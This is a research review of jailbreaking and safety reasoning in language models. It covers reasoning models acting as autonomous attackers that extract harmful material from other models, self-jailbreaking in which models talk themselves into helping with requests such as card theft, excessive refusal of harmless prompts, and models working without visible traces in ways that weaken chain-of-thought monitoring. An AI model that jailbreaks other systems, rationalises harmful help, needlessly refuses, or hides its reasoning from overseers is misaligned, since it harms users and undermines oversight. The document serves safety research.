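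The experiment does show a failure of alignment in the attackers. Models that should refuse harmful requests accepted instructions to obtain harmful material from other models, and three of the four did it well. Some of the models they attacked were of the same generation, so the problem is not limited to outdated models.

But the study does not compare successive generations of attackers or relate an attacker's success to its general ability. The evidence linking success to ability comes from the work on the capability gap. Specialised training can matter as much as general ability. According to *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, attackers with only one billion parameters have jailbroken much larger models after being trained to do so with reinforcement learning.

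The results for the targets also fit poorly with the idea that reasoning models are wearing down older safeguards in general. Llama 3.1 70B, a chat model from 2024, resisted about as well as o4-mini, a newer reasoning model, and much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B, when it should have been one of the easiest targets. Claude 4 Sonnet came out at about the same time as the attackers and resisted nearly all of them. These differences suggest that developers' choices about safety training matter more than a model's age.

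The study included no harmless requests, so it cannot show whether Claude's resistance came with a high over-refusal rate (ORR). Resistance seems fairly easy to increase, since attaching a fixed safety reminder to every message made DeepSeek-R1 much less successful at jailbreaking.

Developers can also use strong attackers to improve their own models. Wallace and colleagues created training tasks in which an attacker steers an ordinary conversation, for example about debugging software, towards prohibited help. A rubric measures how close the target's answer comes to the most harmful one possible. The attacker learns to raise this score, while the target learns to lower it by refusing or helping safely. To keep the attacker from exploiting the scoring, the researchers reject attacks that already contain the prohibited material or are implausible as user conversations.

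Better attackers can therefore lead to better defences, but only in models that someone keeps updating. A company can retrain or replace a model it hosts, but it cannot update copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Those copies will keep the same safety training while attackers get stronger every year.

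## October 2025 to mid-2026: models that reason themselves out of refusing

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) described a failure that, unlike the jailbreaks covered so far, needs no attacker. A user asks for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop and gives no reason. The model writes in its trace that the request is a problem, then that the user may be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and goes on to provide the plan.

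Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model supplies the kind of excuse that an attacker would otherwise have to write. The user only makes a plain request, though attackers can also tamper with a model's safety reasoning from outside. The models had learned to reason from problems in subjects such as mathematics and code, and their training data contained nothing harmful.

### How often it happened

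Yong and Bach tested nine open reasoning models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, built on Qwen, Llama and Phi. They included two of DeepSeek's distilled R1 models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning and three sizes of s1.1, which was trained on only 1,000 reasoning problems. Each model received the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, with no jailbreak, and generated 500 tokens of reasoning.

The reasoning models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95% of the requests, compared with fewer than 5% for the ordinary models they were built on. GPT-5 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and even a score of 2, which could mean a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail, counted as harmful.

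GPT-5 also searched the traces for sentences in which the model talked itself into helping. It found at least one in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, and found none in the other 40% to 80%. Its judgments mostly matched Yong and Bach's labels on 250 traces.

In a hand-sorted sample of 100 traces, one of the most common excuses was that the user had an innocent motive. Models also often treated the request as hypothetical or pointed to some good that might come of helping. The 1,000 training problems for s1.1 contained none of the phrases typical of these excuses, such as "maybe the user", so the model probably picked them up from earlier training. In *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier blames human writing in general, remarking that models learn from "the average of humanity", which he considers rather duplicitous.

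In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning trace correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. This result follows partly from the definition Yong and Bach gave GPT-5, which says that self-jailbreaking happens when a model clearly understands the harm and rationalises helping anyway.

The type of training may matter. Two of the nine models were listed as trained to reason with reinforcement learning, but one of them, Nvidia's Nemotron, started from a distilled R1 model that already had the problem. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can improve reasoning without making a model less safe. Learning to reason therefore probably does not always lead to self-jailbreaking.

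### Harmfulness and compliance inside the model

To look for a cause, Yong and Bach examined the activations of s1.1-7B. They first gave the ordinary Qwen model behind it pairs of opposite instructions, such as to help with everything or to refuse everything. The difference between its average activations in the two conditions gave a compliance direction $v_l$ for each layer $l$. Instructions to judge every request harmful or harmless gave a second direction, for perceived harmfulness. At any point in a text, the model's score on a direction is

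$$\text{score}_l = \frac{\langle h_l, v_l \rangle}{\|V\|}$$

where $h_l$ is the activation at that point and $V$ joins the direction vectors of all the layers into one. A higher score means more of the quality in question. The two directions had little in common, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1.

After reading a harmful request but before any thinking, the Qwen model had a strongly negative compliance score and s1.1-7B had a strongly positive one. Across 102 hand-labelled cases of self-jailbreaking, a sentence containing an excuse then raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived harmfulness score by 2.9. As a control, Yong and Bach kept the earlier text the same and had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. The rewritten sentences changed the compliance score by only −0.2 and the perceived harmfulness score by 0.1.

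This is good evidence that excuses make a request look less harmful to the model, but whether this change produces the harmful answer is less clear. The model refused more often when Yong and Bach pushed its activations back towards "harmful" just after an excuse, but a strong enough push might make it refuse harmless requests too.

The method also gave conflicting results about how harmful the requests looked before the trace began. They looked safe when the direction was computed from the model's answers, but clearly harmful when it was computed from the prompts. Yong and Bach checked one trace with both directions, and perceived harmfulness fell at the excuses each time.

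### Repair with 50 safety examples

Yong and Bach then retrained s1.1-7B from the Qwen model, mixing safety examples from STAR-1 into the 1,000 reasoning problems. STAR-1's traces cite written safety rules, as in deliberative alignment. With just 50 of these examples, the rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, while scores on mathematics and science questions stayed about the same. For a Llama model, the rate of harmful answers fell from 81.7% to 8.1%.

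The repair worked less well against jailbreaks. On WildJailbreak, the repaired Qwen and Llama models still gave harmful answers to 19.7% and 24.6% of prompts. Using all of STAR-1 lowered the Llama figure only to 21.4%, so the repair probably needed more adversarial examples rather than just more examples.

Yong and Bach did not report an over-refusal rate, a serious gap because STAR-1 contains only harmful requests. Wang and colleagues, who created STAR-1, had seen signs of over-refusal in their own models. After they added harmless requests with a similar structure, two models answered 78.1% of the harmless XSTest questions, up from 68.9%, but still refused more than a fifth.

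Other studies disagree about how serious STAR-1's over-refusal is. *STAR-S* (2026) places STAR-1 among the methods with low over-refusal but weak resistance to jailbreaks, while *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) found much higher over-refusal after STAR-1 training than in reasoning models without it.

They also differ on whether more data helps. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* made over-refusal nearly negligible by expanding its training set from 500 to 3,000 examples. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that too many safety examples made models reject harmless requests. The mix of examples may explain the difference, because the first paper's larger set also included a wider variety of harmless requests.

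### Finding the step that overrides the judgement

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) independently studied the same failure in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, and published the final version in July 2026. They divide each trace into three stages. In risk awareness, the model may notice harm; in risk analysis, it considers what the harm means for the request; and in response strategy, it decides how to answer. If the model notices the harm in the first stage but still gives an unsafe answer, something later in the trace has overridden its initial judgement.

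They applied this to several models' answers to 2,000 WildJailbreak requests. Llama Guard judged whether the answers were safe, and a Qwen model judged whether the first stage had identified the risk. The first stage had identified it in nearly 80% of the unsafe cases, and in 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's. Two human experts and Gemini 3 Pro each judged the division into stages accurate about 90% of the time or more. Most errors were at the boundary between analysis and strategy.

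These percentages are higher than Yong and Bach's because the definition is broader. In 57% to 59% of the self-jailbreaks, the model reasoned that adding a warning made it acceptable to answer. It reinterpreted the user's purpose as innocent in only 37% to 41%. For DeepSeek-R1, such reinterpretations account for about 38% of all unsafe answers ($0.937 \times 0.409$), which is within Yong and Bach's range. WildJailbreak also contains prompts written as jailbreaks, so the user may have suggested the innocent purpose in some of these cases.

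Mao and colleagues' repair, Chain-of-Guardrail, changes only the part of the trace that goes wrong. A classifier first identifies the type of override. In the version called Safety Recomposition, the original model then rewrites its risk analysis and response strategy but keeps its recognition of the harm. In Safety Backtrack, it keeps the whole flawed trace and adds a self-check at the end. Training on the flawed part would teach the model to repeat it, so the loss counts only the tokens in the self-check and the answer, $\mathcal{T}$:

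$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written before token $t$. This includes the flawed reasoning, so the model learns to correct it. Training Qwen3-8B on the full trace instead raised PAIR's success rate from 26.8% to 59.8%.

The table compares, on Qwen3-32B, the two versions with methods that train on or constrain the whole trace. Attack success is an average over five safety tests, and the reasoning score is an average over four tests of science, mathematics and coding.

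| Training | Attack success | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 85.8 |
| STAR-1 | 14.9% | 77.0 |
| SafeKey | 9.6% | 75.0 |
| Safety Backtrack | 9.9% | 83.6 |
| Safety Recomposition | 6.1% | 84.9 |

Safety Recomposition had the lowest average attack success rate and reduced reasoning performance by less than one point. However, PAIR succeeded less often against SafeKey, which strengthens a model's internal safety signals, than against Safety Recomposition (10.4% compared with 17.1%). STAR-1 shortened the model's traces on the science questions from about 5,150 tokens to 3,560, which may explain some of its loss in reasoning performance. Safety Recomposition shortened them only to about 4,830.

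The comparison does not prove that targeting the faulty step preserved the reasoning. Mao and colleagues had each model rewrite its own traces, whereas STAR-1's came from DeepSeek-R1, and imitating another model's style can itself be disruptive. They also used 14,000 examples, compared with STAR-1's 1,000, and a learning rate one fifth as high, which makes each update smaller. A fairer test would have the model rewrite its entire trace under the same settings. None of the five safety tests measured over-refusal, so the targeted repair could have the same weakness as the 50-example one.

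### Forgetting, compliance or rationalisation

Researchers have offered three explanations for why harmless training has this effect. The model may have forgotten its refusals, it may have become more compliant in general, or it may be inclined to help and invent reasons to justify doing so.

Yong and Bach argue that their reasoning models have not forgotten how to recognise harm, because the models labelled 95% to 99% of the StrongREJECT requests unsafe when asked. But every request in that test was harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%.

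Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, provide better evidence. They trained simple classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests using the activations of eight chat models, then applied them to 138 versions of those models fine-tuned on harmless data. Refusal weakened considerably in 84 of these versions. At the end of the request, the classifiers still ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 99.8% of the time in every version. But just before the answer began, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions where refusal had weakened considerably, and 87% in the others.

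The models could therefore still recognise harm, but were less likely to act on that recognition. This finding may not apply to self-jailbreaking, because these models answered without reasoning first. Cao and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, but it almost stopped reasoning after most of the fine-tuning, so they drew no conclusions about its behaviour.

A model could also forget how to refuse while still recognising harm. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found that training on mathematics changed the neurons most important for safety more than others, and that the overlap between safety and reasoning in those neurons correlated with forgetting. But lost refusals are easy to recover. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned chat models on 100 harmless examples, which raised attack success from 0% to as much as 85.7%.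 Ten safety examples brought it back to 0%. Ten examples could hardly reteach everything a model had learned about harmful requests, so the harmless fine-tuning had probably left most of it intact.

Greater general compliance accounts for more of the results. s1.1-7B already had a high compliance score before it began its trace. Many harmful answers came without an excuse, and many of Mao and colleagues' models added a warning and then helped. Similarly, in Guo and colleagues' chat models, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but a stronger signal for complying overtook it. After Yong and Bach's repair, about 37% of the traces that led to safe answers still contained self-jailbreaking sentences. The repaired model had become less compliant, and these excuses no longer led it to give harmful answers.

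Mathematics alone does not seem to make models this compliant. Yan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on GSM8K, whose solutions are short, raised harmful answers by only about five percentage points on average. In Cao and colleagues' study, it weakened refusal in just one of the eight models. Yan and colleagues got larger increases when the training traces took shortcuts, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess. When they removed these habits from traces of similar length, harmful answers rose less or fell. The reasoning habits a model learns may therefore matter more than the subject.

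Motivated rationalisation is the hardest explanation to test, because it requires that a tendency to comply comes first and produces the excuse. Yong and Bach's rewriting experiment shows how an excuse changes the model's activations, but not why the model wrote it. A model that honestly misunderstood the user's purpose would show the same drop in perceived harmfulness. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) comes closer to testing it, because its researchers created the motive themselves. They trained models towards certain goals and then gave them rules that conflicted with those goals. The models wrote justifications for breaking the rules and played down the harm.

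*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in poorly aligned reasoning models, the internal signal for refusing dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. This fits less well with the idea that models persuade themselves sentence by sentence as excuses accumulate. Cutting the reasoning short reduced the drop and led to more refusals, so the reasoning still played some part.

Mao and colleagues' results suggest that the excuses play a limited part in producing harmful answers. Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to 41.5% of the WildJailbreak requests with thinking on and to 30.9% with thinking off, when it had no trace in which to make excuses. So some of the excuses in the traces probably accompanied answers that the model would have given anyway.

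## June 2026: does the written thinking decide whether a model refuses?

Some excuses may merely accompany answers that a model would have given anyway, and the same may be true of reasoning that ends in a refusal. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested this on four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. It concluded that the decision to refuse or comply is largely predictable before any visible reasoning, and that the reasoning rarely changes it.

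Their 2,500 harmful prompts consisted of 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and 500 expert-written prompts on national security and public safety. The 2,885 harmless prompts came from three collections that test for needless refusals. The researchers chose difficult collections because the models already did well on most standard ones. Four guard models, which screen other models' outputs, judged the final answers without the traces.

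### Predicting the decision before the trace

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Ri and colleagues trained one to predict refusals from the activations at the first token of the thinking trace, $h_0$:

$$\hat{p}(\text{refusal}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_0 + b)}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The researchers always tested the probe on prompts that it had not seen in training.

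They measured the probe's performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen refused prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. For yes-or-no predictions, its average accuracy on refusals and compliances was 76% to 88%.

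As a control, the researchers trained a second probe on the text of the first token alone. With harmful and harmless prompts pooled, its AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.60, compared with 0.90 to 0.97 for the probe on activations. The first word therefore barely predicts whether the model will refuse. But this control is easy to beat, because reasoning traces often open with the same word whatever the request. A classifier trained on the wording of the whole request would be a stronger control.

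The signal appeared late in the model's reading of the prompt. Probes at 20 points along the prompt did poorly over most of its length and much better near the end, where the model can combine everything it has read. The researchers also measured how far apart refusals and compliances were at each point $t$ of the trace:

$$J(t) = \frac{\|\mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t)\|^2}{\operatorname{tr} \Sigma_W(t)}$$

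Here $\mu_R$ and $\mu_C$ are the average activations for the two outcomes, and the denominator is the variation within each group. The separation was high at the start, dropped during the trace and rose again at the end. Five more models, including the larger Qwen3-32B, had the same pattern.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the outcome, but not that the model uses that information to decide. The probe may partly detect how harmful a request looks, and Cao and colleagues found that chat models can register this without acting on it. Ri and colleagues did not alter the activations to see whether the decision changed.

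Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did this for a different decision, whether a reasoning model calls a tool. They could predict the choice from early activations, in some cases before the first reasoning token. Pushing the activations towards the other choice changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. When the behaviour changed, the model's written reasoning often rationalised the new choice instead of resisting it. An early signal can therefore influence both the decision and the reasons a model gives for it, although the wide range suggests that its influence is sometimes small.

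### Sampling answers from part of a trace

Ri and colleagues next tested how early in the trace the outcome becomes stable. Each model wrote eight traces per prompt. The researchers cut these off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their length and sampled eight final answers from each version. If $q$ is the share of those answers that are refusals, then

$$\text{continuation variance} = 4q(1-q)$$

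At $q = 0.5$, when refusals and compliances are equally common, this is $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1$, the maximum. At $q = 0.95$ it is $4 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.19$. With eight answers, a model that refused at random half the time would average 0.875, because eight random answers often split unevenly.

The average was below 0.2 for all four models after a fifth of the trace, and it fell further as the researchers kept more. Ri and colleagues take this to mean that the later reasoning mostly completes what the model has already begun. However, an average just under 0.2 could mean that nearly every partial trace is about 95% settled, or that more than three quarters are completely settled and the rest are still completely undecided.

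Low continuation variance also has two opposite explanations. Suppose a model writes eight traces for one request, four that always lead to a refusal and four that always lead to help. For each trace, $q$ is either 1 or 0, so the continuation variance is zero even though the trace determines whether the model refuses. The variance is also zero if all eight traces always lead to a refusal, but in that case the request alone may have determined the outcome. Telling these cases apart requires comparing different traces for the same request.

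Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, made this comparison on four open models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model generated five traces for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, and five answers for each trace. The researchers scored every answer for compliance from 0 to 1, then compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores for a prompt with the standard deviation among answers that shared a trace.

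Fixing the trace reduced the variation in all four models, leaving an average standard deviation of only 0.003 for GPT-OSS-20B. On some prompts, the 25 answers split roughly evenly between full refusal and full help (a standard deviation of about 0.5), but the standard deviation fell to about zero once the trace was fixed. For these prompts, the outcome depended on which trace the model wrote. Many other prompts always got a refusal, especially from Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

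For each of two models, Yamaguchi and colleagues then took 32 of the prompts with divided outcomes and had the model rewrite the rest of its trace from successive points. In a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the trace often determined the outcome. For one request, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, the only one of the four models trained with deliberative alignment, the outcome became fixed more gradually over the trace.

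These results are compatible with the probe's success. If all of a model's traces for a request open with the same word, the activations at that word are also the same. The probe can then predict the usual outcome for the request, but not which traces will end in a refusal. It can still be accurate overall if the model responds consistently to most requests, even if the outcome depends on the trace for the rest. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that refusal in an 8-billion-parameter model depended on both its activations and its written trace.

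For each prompt, Ri and colleagues also compared 32 answers with thinking turned on to 32 with it turned off. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Thinking made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both harmful and harmless prompts, and tended to make the other three models comply more with both. Forcing the models to continue past their natural stopping point changed little.

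Up to 30% of majority outcomes changed, which is hard to reconcile with the view that thinking only rationalises a decision already made. There is better support for the criticism that thinking did not help these models tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Changes of stance within a trace

Traces sometimes look like real deliberation, with the model leaning one way and then the other. To see whether this affects the answer, Ri and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 label each sentence in four traces for each of 500 prompts as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. In a check on a separate sample, all three labellers agreed on 64.4% of the segments and each chose a different label for only 1.3%.

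Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one change of stance, depending on the model. For each change, the researchers sampled 100 final answers from the trace up to the old stance and 100 from the trace up to the end of the new one. They calculated the effect as

$$\Delta = s\,(q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{before}})$$

where each $q$ is a refusal rate, and $s$ is $+1$ if the text turns towards refusal and $-1$ if it turns towards compliance. Suppose the text turns towards refusal and the refusal rate rises from 40% to 85%. Then $\Delta = 0.45$, and the new sentences have done what they appeared to do. If the text turns towards compliance but the refusal rate only drops from 97% to 96%, then $\Delta = 0.01$, and the apparent change of mind has had almost no effect.

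Like the second example, most changes (between 71% and 92%) had no statistically significant effect. About three quarters of the changes came when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed. But of the changes that did have an effect, 87% to 98% moved the answer in the direction the text stated. Ri and colleagues take this as a sign that the desired behaviour exists but is rare.

The four models differed considerably. Qwen3-8B changed stance an average of 1.20 times per trace, but only 8% of those changes (0.10 per trace) had a significant effect. GPT-OSS-20B changed stance much less often, 0.32 times per trace, but 28% of its changes (0.09 per trace) had a significant effect. This pattern fits the gradual decisions that Yamaguchi and colleagues saw in GPT-OSS-20B.

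The analysis probably misses some useful reasoning. With 100 answers on each side, it would usually fail to detect a rise in the refusal rate from 50% to 60%. It also covers only reversals of stance, so it leaves out traces with steadily accumulating reasons to refuse, even if each step makes a refusal more likely.

### Nine defences on the same models

Ri and colleagues tested nine defences that aim to improve safety reasoning by adding text to the trace or by further training. PSR regularly prompts the model to check whether its text so far is harmful and makes it rewrite harmful passages. SafeRemind inserts reminders when the model seems about to settle on an answer, and SafePath starts each trace with a short safety phrase. The other six defences retrain the model. Among these, R1-ACT trains it to include an explicit assessment of harm in the trace, ThinkSafe trains it on safe responses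 it wrote itself, and RAPO rewards it for matching the amount of safety analysis to the risk.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) and over-refusal rate (ORR) for two of the models. Lower is better for both.

| Defence | Qwen3-8B, ASR | Qwen3-8B, ORR | GPT-OSS-20B, ASR | GPT-OSS-20B, ORR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| PSR | 86.9% | 6.1% | 29.8% | 42.7% |
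| SafeRemind | 80.8% | 11.0% | 21.3% | 49.2% |
| SafePath | 68.2% | 13.5% | 22.5% | 48.8% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 71.7% | 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% | 71.0% | 19.4% |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% | 37.8% | 54.6% | 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 18.8% | 52.3% |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 44.0% | 67.5% |
| STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% | 26.4% | 68.6% |

No defence lowered both ASR and ORR on any of the four models. ThinkSafe reduced Qwen3-8B's ASR from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its ORR from 6.0% to 44.6%. STAR-1 lowered GPT-OSS-20B's ORR from 44.9% to 14.8% but raised its ASR from 26.5% to 71.7%.

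STAR-1's result on GPT-OSS-20B is surprising because STAR-1 trains only on harmful requests and made Qwen3-8B refuse much more. One possible explanation is that training on another model's traces disrupted the deliberative alignment GPT-OSS-20B already had. Ri and colleagues also kept each method's original data and optimiser settings for every model, and settings designed for one model may suit another poorly. The result shows that a safety training method can fail badly on a new model, though better settings might fix it.

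Requiring both rates to improve is a strict test, especially for Qwen3-8B, which already had little over-refusal. Given 2,000 prompts, half of them harmful, it would handle 1,071 correctly without a defence and 1,245 after ThinkSafe, at the measured rates. For GPT-OSS-20B, STAR-1 would lower the number from 1,286 to 1,135. These totals treat both kinds of error as equally bad, though often they aren't. A fairer test of ThinkSafe would make the original model more cautious by some simpler means until its ASR matched ThinkSafe's, and then compare the over-refusal rates.

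The defences that add text also made traces less deliberative by Ri and colleagues' measure. For Olmo-3 and Phi-4, all three cut both total and effective stance changes by more than 60%. Training on a model's own traces also reduced both. Training on traces from elsewhere, as STAR-1 does, weakened the early signal and reduced total stance changes, but left the number of effective ones about the same.

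In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, which independently describes safety reasoning as often a "rubber stamp", the researchers tried to train models to explore before deciding. On harmful prompts, their method, SEAR, scores the trace $z$ and the answer $y$ separately:

$$r_h(z) = \min\big(H(z),\, 0.3\big), \qquad r_s(y) = 1 - H(y)$$

where $H$ is a harmfulness score from 0 to 1. The model gets credit for considering harmful possibilities in its trace, up to a limit, and for ending with a safe answer. Each reward applies only to its own part of the text. On harmless prompts, the model gets a reward for being helpful.

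The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance between safety and over-refusal among open models of similar type and size. It also resisted attacks that tamper with the trace better than models trained in the usual way. This suggests that different training could make better use of the trace. But the method deliberately puts harmful material in the trace, which is a serious drawback if users can read it. The reward also doesn't directly check that the exploration informs the answer, so the model might learn to write harmful thoughts as a routine before refusing. The researchers think that including harmless prompts in the training discourages this.

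### Early decisions on easy and hard questions

An early decision can still be a good one. Ri and colleagues accept that some prompts are clear enough for a model to decide immediately, and work on ordinary questions supports this explanation. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at different points in their traces. On MMLU, where most questions mainly need recall, they could often do so from the activations long before the trace revealed an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, their predictions were much less accurate at first and improved gradually as the model reasoned.

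*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a similar pattern in five smaller models. Probes applied before any reasoning scored at least 0.988 on a task of spotting anachronisms, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on a logic task where writing out the reasoning helped most.

The results in the table make it unlikely that the early decisions Ri and colleagues reported were mostly easy and correct. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts, so most of its decisions on them were wrong. GPT-OSS-20B wrongly refused nearly half of the harmless ones. A model may misclassify a jailbreak prompt as harmless from the start, making the decision easy but wrong. Deliberation should help in such cases, but for these models it mostly didn't.

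All four main models have 20 billion parameters or fewer. Larger ones may behave differently, but they won't necessarily rely more on their traces. Boppana and colleagues found that larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family settled on their MMLU answers earlier, probably because they had learned more. A larger model might likewise identify more harmful requests immediately and reason only about the difficult ones.

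Ri and colleagues did not test conversations with several turns, which limits what can be concluded from their results about autonomous attackers. In the attacks that Hagendorff and colleagues studied, each message could look fairly harmless, and the purpose became clear only gradually. A trace might matter more in such conversations, because the model has to connect each new message with earlier ones, or it might matter less, if a long friendly conversation has already inclined the model to help.

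### An experiment that could settle the question

OpenAI argued that deliberative alignment made o1 safer while reducing needless refusals. GPT-OSS-20B, trained with the same method, had the lowest ASR of Ri and colleagues' four models but the highest ORR. It refused 58.1% of the harmless prompts in a hard set from OR-Bench but only 7.9% of those in XSTest, close to the 6% that OpenAI reported for o1. Ri and colleagues' results don't contradict OpenAI's figures, but they suggest that the balance between safety and needless refusals is much worse on harder prompts.

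If deliberative alignment mainly teaches a model to recognise forbidden requests as soon as it reads them, the model can be safer even though its traces have little effect on whether it refuses. This may not matter much to someone who only wants fewer harmful answers, but it matters a great deal to a developer who reads the trace to check why a model refused, or who pays for longer thinking in the hope of better decisions.

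A decisive experiment would need to separate the effect of training from the effect of the written trace. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same requests and answers, include policy-based traces for only one copy, and test both with thinking on and off. If the traces help when the model decides whether to refuse, the copy trained on them should have a lower ASR and ORR than the other with thinking on, and lose most of that advantage with thinking off. If it keeps the advantage, training has changed how the model responds even without thinking.

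The researchers would also need to change the reasons in a trace while keeping the request the same. For the teacher who wants a sample scam email, one version of the trace could include the statement that the policy permits material for teaching people about fraud, and another the statement that it does not. Neither version should contain a verdict such as "so I should refuse", because the model could repeat it without using the reasons. As a control, some edits should change the wording but not the meaning. If only the changes in meaning alter the decision, the model is using the reasons. The test should include borderline requests and conversations with several turns, and the researchers should report both error rates.

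### Reasoning that never appears in the trace

Even this experiment would show only how a model uses its written reasons. A capable model may also weigh a request internally, without writing anything down, so a decision that a probe can detect before the first word might still follow some real deliberation.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has evidence that models can now do much more work in this way. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

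In one of AISI's tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the test could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

A separate estimate using a broader set of tasks is similar but very uncertain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the tasks the model can complete half the time without visible reasoning are probably 15 to 40 minutes long, but could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that this length would reach about 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

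OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to base models that predict text better and to some changes in architecture. The researchers expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models get more intelligent. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what they write in their traces. The newer models AISI tested were better at leaving out specified content when told to, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

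None of these tests measured refusals. But deciding whether to help with a scam email probably takes less work than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a frontier model may well be able to do it without a written trace. Results from GPT-OSS-20B can't show whether frontier models actually decide this way. Outside researchers usually can't run the necessary experiment on commercial models because the companies withhold the raw traces and activations, so the developers would have to run it.

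## 2026: protecting deployed models from reasoning attackers

A company that builds a product on another company's model usually cannot retrain the model or read its raw thinking trace, but it can change the model's input and check its output. The simplest such defence is an extra instruction, which Hagendorff and colleagues tried against their strongest attacker.

### A safety reminder on every message

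The researchers attached a fixed reminder to every message that reached the target. It instructed the target to refuse firmly if any earlier message had requested, encouraged or escalated towards something harmful. DeepSeek-R1 then attacked the nine targets with ten randomly chosen requests. Only five of the 900 answers got the top harm score. The average score was 0.855 out of 5, compared with 1.844 for DeepSeek-R1 in the main experiment.

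These figures are close to those for DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning attacker, which was tested without a reminder. A reminder of a few lines therefore removed most of DeepSeek-R1's advantage over a much weaker attacker. The average maximum score fell less sharply, from 4.019 to 2.552, which suggests that many targets still gave partly harmful answers.

The researchers did not tell DeepSeek-R1 about the reminder or rewrite its instructions to get round it. They also did not test whether the reminder makes a model less helpful, though its wording makes needless refusals likely. For example, if a user angrily asks how to hurt a colleague and, two messages later, asks how to make a formal complaint instead, a target model that follows the reminder exactly would refuse to help with the complaint.

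Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, also improved a much newer model's handling of harmful requests, both in single messages and over several turns, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

But instructions fail badly against some attacks. *Capability-Routed Guard* (Liu, Wu and Sakuma, 2026) tested Goal Priority, which instructs a model to put safety before helpfulness. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it cut one attack's success rate from 78% to 1%, but another's only from 100% to 85%. On o4-mini, it raised the share of harmless XSTest questions left unanswered from 4.8% to 8.4%.

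### Guard models that reason

Hagendorff and colleagues also considered having judge models check every answer before the user receives it, but thought this would be too slow and expensive. Guard models do a similar job at lower cost. The simplest ones, such as Llama Guard, give a verdict immediately, while a reasoning guard first writes an analysis.

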